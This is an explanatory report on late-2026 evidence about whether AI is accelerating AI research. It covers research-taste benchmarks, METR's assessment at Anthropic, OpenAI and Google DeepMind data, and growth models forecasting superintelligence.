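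The best agent managed this on 2.5% of the 240 projects, or about six. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about a hundred projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With this many projects, luck would rarely move a score by more than six or seven points, so it probably doesn't explain Fable 5.2's lead of about 20 points.

This result is some of the best evidence that progress extends beyond work a computer can check. A person has to look at an animation to judge it, and the projects vary far more than METR's software tasks. The result also makes it harder to argue that AI companies have only trained their models to pass automatic tests.

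Fable 5.2 is still a long way from superintelligence. It fell short on almost 60% of the projects, and the professionals it was compared with were not the best in the world. A second freelancer wouldn't match the first on every project either, so the human score to beat is somewhere below 100%. The index also leaves out work that requires teamwork or a continuing conversation with the client, which may be why the model did so well here but failed Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

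### Research taste

Research taste is a researcher's judgment about which problems to work on, which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results. *TastyBench* distinguishes strategic taste (choosing a problem) from tactical taste (choosing how to approach it).

Forecasters often treat research taste as the last advantage that human researchers will have over AI, and it is most of the difference between an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher. Once AI can do all the programming, a company can have as many experiments coded as it likes, but it has a limited number of chips to run them on. A researcher whose taste lets them learn the same thing with half as much computing power is then as valuable as a second set of chips.

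*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the tactical part with eight open-ended tasks in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn kept these tasks secret so that no model could train on them, but published one sample task that is not in the test. In the sample task, the researcher chooses 500 million fragments of text from a pool of about 5 billion, in nine languages, to train a small language model. The score is the model's average loss across the languages.

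The AI being tested describes each experiment to a second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, which writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. The first AI then plans the next experiment, and this repeats until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, many from leading AI companies and universities, who worked under the same limits and also used Opus 4.8 to code and run their experiments. The experts could not use AI to plan experiments, but they were paid to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. Their best attempt on each task became the baseline.

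The main measure is the compute multiplier. It compares how much chip time the expert and the AI needed to reach the same score, which is the final score of whichever did worse:

compute multiplier = expert's chip time / AI's chip time

If an expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and the AI reaches the same score after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the AI, because it sets the AI's average run against the best of about three experts. A run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

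Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before that. But Jaffe and Sherburn also scored the quality of AI's final results, regardless of the chip time used, and those scores doubled only every 14.6 months, with no significant acceleration.

The two measures can differ this much because experiments have diminishing returns. Suppose an expert's result improves by only 5% between hour 20 and hour 40. An AI whose results are 5% better at every stage will match the expert's 40-hour score in 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2. A company short of chips would benefit from that saving, but "2.3 times the taste of an expert" sounds like a much bigger difference in ability than a 5% better result.

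### How much of taste the tasks capture

Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, so their experiment did not test strategic taste. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to testing it in *TASTE*, where they showed AI models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers.

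The human advantage may be smaller than it looks. According to a reply in the online discussion of *TASTE*, the researchers agreed more often than chance only after they discussed their differences and revised their scores. The models had no such discussion. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers' opinions, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. Still, Kinniment and colleagues found in November that none of AI's designs for new tests were useful, which also suggests a weakness in strategic taste.

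TasteVal also may not be able to show whether people still have an advantage over AI at invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention to improve a solution.

Real research also rarely comes with a reliable score. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and gave the AI no feedback on its score. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. If AI loses about half its efficiency in messier conditions, that would set it back by one doubling, which takes three months at the recent rate. The experts had worked with the score visible,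 so their efficiency might also have dropped if it had been hidden.

Models' ability to predict how an experiment will turn out is improving more slowly than a doubling every three months. When Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on 1,173 experiments, the best models had closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it around October 2030. This ability looks like a central part of research taste, because a researcher who can predict results well doesn't need to run as many experiments.

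### Short tasks and long projects

AI slowed experts down in the METR trial but beat them in TasteVal. Much of the difference is probably due to better models in TasteVal. But the experts in the METR trial also had five years of experience with their own projects, whereas those in TasteVal had at most 16 hours to prepare for someone else's problem. Researchers at AI companies know their own work thoroughly and remember what has already failed, so TasteVal may underestimate them.

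Short tests can also hide the harm done by bad research habits. The strongest human experts in TasteVal first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. Mistaking luck for progress does little harm in a 40-hour contest, but in a long project other researchers may spend months building on the mistake.

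Other features of short tests make AI look worse than it is. Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to optimize the models' performance and spent about a thirtieth as much on each AI run as on each expert. When they made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, although the interval includes no gain. Newer models also make better use of extra time. After 30 hours of chip time, 21% of GPT-5's runs were still improving, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. A longer test might therefore favor the newest models more.

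When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into the AI Futures Project's model, using Kokotajlo's settings from August, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance of superintelligence before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that AI gets better at choosing problems as fast as it gets better at planning experiments, which the results from *TASTE* and METR give some reason to doubt. It also assumes that taste improves as fast in research on thousands of chips as in research on one, which no published test has measured.

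## Measurements from inside the AI companies

AI companies use thousands of chips at once for research, so their own records could show whether AI speeds up work on that scale. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic opened many of its records to METR, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind published some of theirs. The results range from a doubling of the pace of progress at Anthropic to no significant change at Google DeepMind.

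### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on November 5. METR's staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyze the data.

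Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of its algorithms over time, its headcount, its spending on AI agents and the computing power it used for training. It also shared records that credited past progress to particular employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR's conclusions about them therefore depend on Anthropic's own testing.

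METR measured progress using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The unreleased models add the most to what outsiders already knew, because the public ones did not rule out that Mythos was a one-time jump. Anthropic calculated in April that its index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year and that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend. Later models would stay about 5.8 points above the trend if Mythos was a one-time jump, but the gap would grow by another point each month if progress had become 1.9 times as fast.

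METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* With those models included, a lasting change looked more plausible than a single jump. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the three models also explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published with its Claude Haiku 5.5 model.

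### How firm the figure is

| Basis of METR's estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgment, including unpublished evidence | About 2 (METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3) |

The 95% interval is too narrow because it covers only the error in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Brinsa reports that other assumptions gave the range in the second row, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

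The figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was, or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, offers a third explanation, that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors.

A forecast of superintelligence depends on how fast the best models improve, and a company that catches up doesn't make them improve faster. The 1.4 figure is therefore the better guide to the past year's progress across the industry. But catching up can't explain much further growth in Anthropic's scores, because its models are now at or near the top of the public index. If those scores keep rising at the recent rate for another year, Naam's explanation won't account for the increase.

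Most of the METR team settled on a speed-up of "about twice" for well-specified tasks, but some members disagreed. Zvi notes that the team did not expect substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who reach a conclusion they did not expect deserve some extra trust, though they can still misread the data.

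### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI caused most, perhaps 80%, of the acceleration by October 2026. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, AI added 0.8 times the old pace and everything else added 0.2 times. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, but it is confident that training compute did not start growing faster.

The interviews suggest that AI helps researchers test more ideas. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. They mostly described AI as an assistant. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, but researchers saw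 "signs of life" that this could soon change.

Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half after accounting for growth in experiment compute. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because companies run experiments on separate compute. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano make a broader argument, which Naam summarizes, that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. They leave open how much AI contributed.

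METR saw Anthropic's headcount and computing figures before it made its guess, an advantage these critics lack. Also, an input can help explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before. If Anthropic had doubled its experiment compute every year since 2023, for example, that would help explain steady progress but not the speedup in late 2025. METR's published figures don't show how much each stage of training contributed to the acceleration, so outsiders can't test its 80% figure against the critics' alternatives.

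There is also no exact way to divide credit for the acceleration between AI and chips, because each makes the other more useful. Suppose AI alone would make progress 1.4 times as fast, and extra chips alone would do the same. Together they would make it 1.96 times as fast. Removing either one would eliminate 58% of Anthropic's gain, so someone could truthfully credit either with most of the acceleration.

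The cause of the speed-up still matters for a forecast, because growth from hiring and buying chips slows when the money runs out, whereas a speed-up from AI could grow as the AI improves. If AI accounts for half of the speed-up and the overall pace is 1.3 times the old one, AI has added 15% to the old pace. If it accounts for 80% and the pace has tripled, AI has added 160%. The evidence is consistent with any figure in that range, though one near the middle is more likely than either end.

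METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in the finding. The finding does not imply that progress will speed up, and METR did not claim that there are no bottlenecks between now and superintelligence.

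### What readers have to take on trust

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks.

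The estimate of "about twice" requires the least trust in METR, because the published benchmark analysis gives nearly the same number. Readers have to rely on METR much more for the 80% and for the finding on bottlenecks. Zvi thinks METR is hinting at a stronger case than it was allowed to make. He may be right, but METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together, so publishing all of it might not end the dispute.

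METR disclosed some other reasons for caution. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions match his own. He defended the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress. McCandlish's reason is plausible, but it also means that the public will see less of the evidence for acceleration as that evidence gets better. On November 5, McCandlish promised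 Anthropic's own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks".

Anthropic's earlier public estimate was lower than its private one. In August, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in that version implied a factor of 1.97. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

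In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that Anthropic's policy calls acceleration "dramatic" if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

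METR's figures don't quite establish that recent progress is double the earlier sustained rate. METR compares recent progress with Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but says Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. If an earlier sustained rate was faster than that pace, recent progress would be less than double it.

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees give far higher figures than METR does. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

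METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and faster work by individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. A twelvefold increase in useful work would let researchers do a year's work in a month, but the index shows about two years of progress in a year. Slow training runs and scarce chips could explain part of the difference, and misjudgment like that of the programmers in METR's 2025 trial probably explains some too.

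Redwood Research made a similar objection when Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold productivity gain. Taken literally, a fourfold gain would mean AI helps as much as making every technical employee four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a gain that large very unlikely, and adds that believing it would radically shorten the author's timelines.

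More careful surveys give smaller estimates. In a survey METR (2026) reported in May, the median respondent said AI made their work 3 times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The difference makes sense because people use AI for many tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. That was around the time of METR's trial, so even the smaller estimates could be too high.

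Anthropic has misread a survey of its own staff before. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The company was using the survey to argue that its AI could not yet automate research, so exaggeration isn't the only problem with such surveys.

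Counting code avoids relying on impressions, but it can overstate gains in productivity. Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) argues that the increase still implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' total output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others among his colleagues at METR disagree.

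A simple model shows how much that condition matters. In the model, research output is proportional to code raised to the power ⅓ times other work raised to the power ⅔, so doubling both doubles output. Eight times as much code then doubles output if other work stays the same. But if half the new code is padding, useful code increases only fourfold, and output rises by a factor of about 1.6. Padding is a serious possibility, since programmers in METR's 2025 trial wrote more code with AI but didn't finish sooner.

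Anthropic's internal tests give a better idea of what its models can do. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also repeatedly tests how much its models can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the test code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These are large gains on real engineering problems, but a 52-fold speed-up on the test doesn't make Anthropic's actual training 52 times as fast, because its engineers have already optimized much of the code used for that training.

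### OpenAI's record of research tasks

OpenAI published reports on its own research on September 6 and November 18, 2026. They include how often AI succeeds at the tasks researchers actually give it, information METR could not publish about Anthropic. The September report covered January to July month by month. The November report extended the series and changed some of the methods.

OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in March and 46% by October. Success varied widely by type of work, and people still supplied most of the key ideas.

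A 46% success rate would let researchers get through these tasks only about 1.85 times as fast, because they would still have to do the other 54% themselves. That assumes they hand over every such task and can instantly see which attempts worked. If checking each attempt takes a quarter as long as doing the task, the speedup drops to about 1.27 times. It also applies only to this kind of work, and researchers with time to spare may still have to wait for chips.

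This helps explain why OpenAI's overall progress has sped up so little. Its internal capability index has risen 16.4 points a year, only 17% faster than the public trend of 14. OpenAI nonetheless aims to build an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028, and says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express.

### Google DeepMind and the difference between companies

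Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to the news site Decrypt. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

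According to The News International, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview published on November 29 that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have been thinking of newer models than the October report covered. He may also have used the term loosely, for any help that AI gives to AI research. AI can be a major factor in progress without making it faster than before, for example if it makes up for ideas getting harder to find. Without newer measurements, the October report is better evidence than the interview.

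| Company | Recent pace of its capability index | Role of people in research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.9 times its own earlier pace | AI mostly assists |
| OpenAI | 1.17 times the public trend | Most key ideas are human |
| Google DeepMind | Steady | 88% of code changes need a person |

Some of the disagreement comes from the baselines. METR compared Anthropic's progress with Anthropic's own earlier progress, which may have been slow, whereas OpenAI compared its progress with the public trend. For models from all developers together, METR found an acceleration of only 1.4, much closer to OpenAI's 1.17. METR also included models that had finished training only weeks earlier. If the acceleration is recent, an analysis that ends a few months sooner will show less of it.

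The amount of code that AI writes doesn't explain the difference. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, and AI also writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but only Anthropic's index shows a large acceleration. Anthropic's researchers may have found better ways to use AI, or coding may never have been what slowed Google DeepMind down.

Company interests could also affect the figures. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down, so evidence of rapid acceleration was useful for both. But exaggeration doesn't fit the August report, in which Anthropic told the public less than its private data suggested. METR also chose its own methods, so deliberate exaggeration by Anthropic is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

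The three sets of figures are consistent with each other if AI is modestly speeding up progress at the leading companies, perhaps by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, with Anthropic near the top of that range or somewhat above it. They are harder to fit with a doubling of the pace across the whole industry. They don't rule out a doubling at Anthropic alone, which matters because one company would be enough to produce superintelligence.

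### Naam's nine and sixteen minutes

Naam uses the OpenAI and Google data to dispute the time-horizon trend. He calculates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons projected from capability scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. The AI 2027 scenario was off by a factor of more than 100. Naam says the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

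He fairly adjusted OpenAI's result upward, because researchers sometimes assign ambiguous or impossible tasks and software tools sometimes fail. Such problems greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If a tenth of all tasks are impossible, AI has to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a success curve as steep as the one METR measured for Mythos, that alone would cut the horizon by more than half.

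Much of the remaining gap may come from METR's practice of timing people who are new to a project. If these newcomers need ten times as long as a company's own researchers, a 16-minute task at OpenAI would take them 160 minutes. Naam knows this and points out that his gaps are larger than tenfold. But a tenfold correction reduces the gap at OpenAI from 33-fold to 3.3-fold, or about six months of progress if horizons double every 105 days. If insiders are only three times as fast, the gap is still 11-fold, or about a year of progress. A delay of six months or a year would matter to a forecast for 2027 but not much to one for 2030.

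A widening gap would be a bigger problem, but the evidence for one is weaker. Google has published data for only one period, which can't show a trend, and the change at OpenAI covers four months. Researchers also change what they delegate as AI improves, so its overall success rate can fall even when it gets better at every kind of task. Suppose AI succeeds at 80% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones, and three-quarters of its tasks are routine. Its overall success rate is 65%. A better model raises those rates to 90% and 40%, so researchers give it more hard tasks, and only a quarter of its tasks are now routine. The overall rate falls to 52.5%.

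This bias can also go the other way, since researchers may learn which tasks suit AI and assign it more of those. Only testing every model on the same tasks would show which effect is larger.

OpenAI's results on longer tasks suggest faster progress than Naam's 80% line. If the success curve kept the steepness that METR found for Mythos, the rise from 23% to 46% between March and October means that horizons grew about 3.4-fold in seven months, doubling roughly every four months. That is close to METR's fast rate. AI may have improved quickly on long tasks while continuing to fail at a minority of short ones, which would limit the 80% horizon much more than the 50% one.

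An 80% horizon of 16 minutes also doesn't mean that AI goes astray after 16 minutes of work. If every 16-minute stretch carried a separate 20% chance of ruining the task, AI would complete only about 11% of tasks ten times as long, but OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks in roughly that range. They must recover from many of their mistakes, and a good part of their failures must come from particular tasks that they can't do, whether short or long. Naam's figures are a strong argument against leaving AI to do research unsupervised today, since a company can't yet tell in advance which tasks AI can't do.

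## Models of AI speeding up its own development

AI already helps researchers at all three companies, and the shortest forecasts depend on that help growing as AI improves. Good's 1965 *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* contains the original version of this idea. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

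"Unquestionably" goes too far, because the argument includes no estimate of how large each improvement would be. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, the second designs one 5% better than itself, and each later gain is half the one before. Improvement never stops, but the total gain is only about 21%. If the gains grow instead, improvement soon becomes very fast.

### The growth equation

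Economists model research as a process that turns effort into ideas. AI forecasters use the same kind of equation for software:

*g* = *c* × (*L*^*a* × *C*^(1−*a*))^*k* × *S*^(−*b*)

- *S* is the quality of AI software. When *S* doubles, a company gets the same results from half as much computing power.
- *g* is the percentage rate at which *S* grows, and *c* is a constant.
- *L* is research labor, both human and AI.
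- *C* is experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas.
- *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labor relative to compute. If *a* is 0.5, doubling labor alone raises total research effort by 41%.
- *k* sets how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work.
- *b* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 0.3, each doubling of *S* cuts the growth rate by 19% unless effort increases.

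As long as people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *S*. If *C* stays fixed, the growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(*ak* − *b*). Growth speeds up if *ak* is greater than *b* and slows down if *ak* is smaller.

The table shows one case of each kind. In both, *a* is 0.5, *k* is 1 and the first doubling of *S* takes six months.

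| | *b* = 0.3 (accelerating) | *b* = 0.7 (fading) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 21 months |
| All ten doublings | 2.9 years | 10 years |

In the accelerating case, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, so infinitely many would fit into less than four years. Real software must eventually reach some limit, so this can't happen, and the equation doesn't show where that limit is. In the fading case, software still becomes about 1,000 times better in ten years with no extra chips, so superintelligence could arrive without an explosion, though probably later.

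### How much AI must be helping already

METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Cotra used this estimate to work out how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves.

Better algorithms are only one source of AI progress. Growth in training compute is another, and it has not sped up, so in Cotra's calculation algorithms have to account for the whole increase. If each source used to contribute half, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for overall progress to double (½ × 3 + ½ = 2). If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

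Researchers also need compute to test their algorithms. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, which means *a* is 0.5. Speeding up algorithms by 2 to 3 times then requires 4 to 9 times as much labor, the square of the speed-up.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep the pace constant. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about 10. The growth equation gives a similar answer. If software normally triples in quality every year but has improved 2.5 times as fast for six months, it is 2.3 times better than it would have been. With *b* at 0.3, this raises the labor required from 6.3 times the old amount to about 10 times.

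A tenfold gain here is worth much more than a tenfold increase in staff, since ten people working together rarely get ten times as much done as one person. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She notes that her estimate is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's employees report.

The answer depends heavily on *a*. In an April essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt put the exponent at 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute. With these values, Cotra's range of 4 to 9 becomes 3.5 to 7.4. Greenblatt also considered exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor, which gives a much wider range. The table assumes that algorithms contribute two-thirds of progress and leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

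| Exponent on labor | Labor gain needed to double overall progress | Effect of doubling labor again on algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 times | +23% |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 6.3 times | +41% |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's best guess) | 5.3 times | +46% |
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | +62% |

Anthropic gave a far higher figure in April. It wrote that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the gain it was observing. Its staff had estimated that gain at fourfold, so doubling progress would take about a fortyfold gain, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25 in Greenblatt's formula. Greenblatt was very skeptical of Anthropic's figure.

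A measured doubling in the pace of AI development is compatible with quite different futures, depending on labor's exponent. If the exponent is low, AI is already helping enormously, but further help from it will add little. If it is high, AI has helped less so far and could still speed up progress much more.

The estimates are also hard to reconcile over time. In April, Greenblatt guessed that AI was making Anthropic's researchers about 1.55 times as fast. If the true figure was 10 by October, the gain beyond normal speed grew from 0.55 to 9, doubling every six weeks. In August, Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had assumed that the equivalent gain in coding doubled every five months. Either Greenblatt's guess was too low, METR's estimate is too high, or the formula is wrong.

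### From a doubled pace to superintelligence in a year

Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, and says a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In the past year, Anthropic made about as much progress as would have taken two years at the old rate. If, for example, the next two years' worth took six months, the two after that took three months, and the time kept halving, eight years' worth would take just over eleven months, and any amount of progress would take less than twelve.

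The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that each two years' worth of progress takes half as long as the last. If it takes 80% as long instead, the coming year brings only about 2.6 years' worth. Forecasters have to guess this ratio from one acceleration at one company. Zvi points out in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that small changes in the rate of acceleration can change the date dramatically. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028, even with no attempt to slow down.

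The one-year extrapolation also assumes that AI caused most of the speed-up, that each improvement in AI will add at least as much to research as the last, and that a shortage of chips won't slow progress. It further assumes that several years' worth of gains on well-specified tasks would amount to superintelligence. Each assumption is plausible for some amount of progress, but the extrapolation requires all of them to hold over a far larger range than anyone has observed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that the debate most needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

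### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project tries to replace this kind of simple extrapolation with a simulation of the whole process. It runs the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain numbers and uses the spread of results as its forecast. The original version, released in December 2025, has three stages.

The first stage ends with an Automated Coder. The model estimates how much effective compute this milestone requires, then simulates when a company will have that much, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff and for help from AI. It estimated the requirement only from METR's time horizons until *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added methods based on revenue and on how much AI helps programmers.

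The programmer method also has a simple version that uses only three numbers. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain beyond normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. If AI were making programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the same calculation would give May 2029. The full model lets the doubling time shrink, so it gives earlier dates.

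In the second stage, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher, which makes it a Superhuman AI Researcher. This stage is short if AI already has good taste when coding becomes fully automatic, or if its taste improves quickly. In August, Lifland estimated that the best researchers' taste was worth about four times as much as a median researcher's. Because of early results from the TasteVal experiments, he also assumed that AI's taste would improve faster than he had previously assumed.

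The third stage runs from there to superintelligence, which here means AI that leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Coding matters less and less in this stage because the company runs short of experiment compute. The fastest runs usually involve what the group calls a taste-only singularity, in which better taste produces better AI quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This is the condition *ak* > *b* again, with taste in place of the number of researchers.

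In many runs the feedback loop fades, and superintelligence comes only once more chips are available. With Lifland's December 2025 settings, going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence took less than a year in 26% of runs and less than three years in 43%. He raised these figures to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, partly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and producing chips.

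The group says that only some of the model's inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. It also describes the step from skill at AI research to general ability as very rough. The model is therefore less informative about superintelligence than about AI research.

### The November methods

After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher.

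| Method | What it relies on | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | The recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help to researchers | Reports from Anthropic's staff | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks at each level of automation | A chart from Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point of the capability index | The recent pace, plus staff reports in one version | July or December 2027 |
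| Davidson's toy model | The assumption that software alone can keep accelerating progress | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's runs that match METR's estimate | METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first method gives two dates only two months apart, one of which ignores uncertainty about the inputs. The fourth gives December if the staff reports are accurate, and July if AI contributed nothing meaningful until a year ago. Most of these methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their estimates are conservative in that respect. But staff may exaggerate how much AI helps.

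For the last and most elaborate method, Lifland and colleagues ran the AI Futures Model and kept only the runs in which AI made progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. Half of those runs reached a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later because many of the remaining runs had slower growth.

Filtering in this way treats METR's estimate as certain, but even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Its report should then raise the probability that the speed-up is real from 4% to only 25%. Someone who trusts the old model less should raise the probability further, but also has less reason to trust that model's predictions about what happens next.

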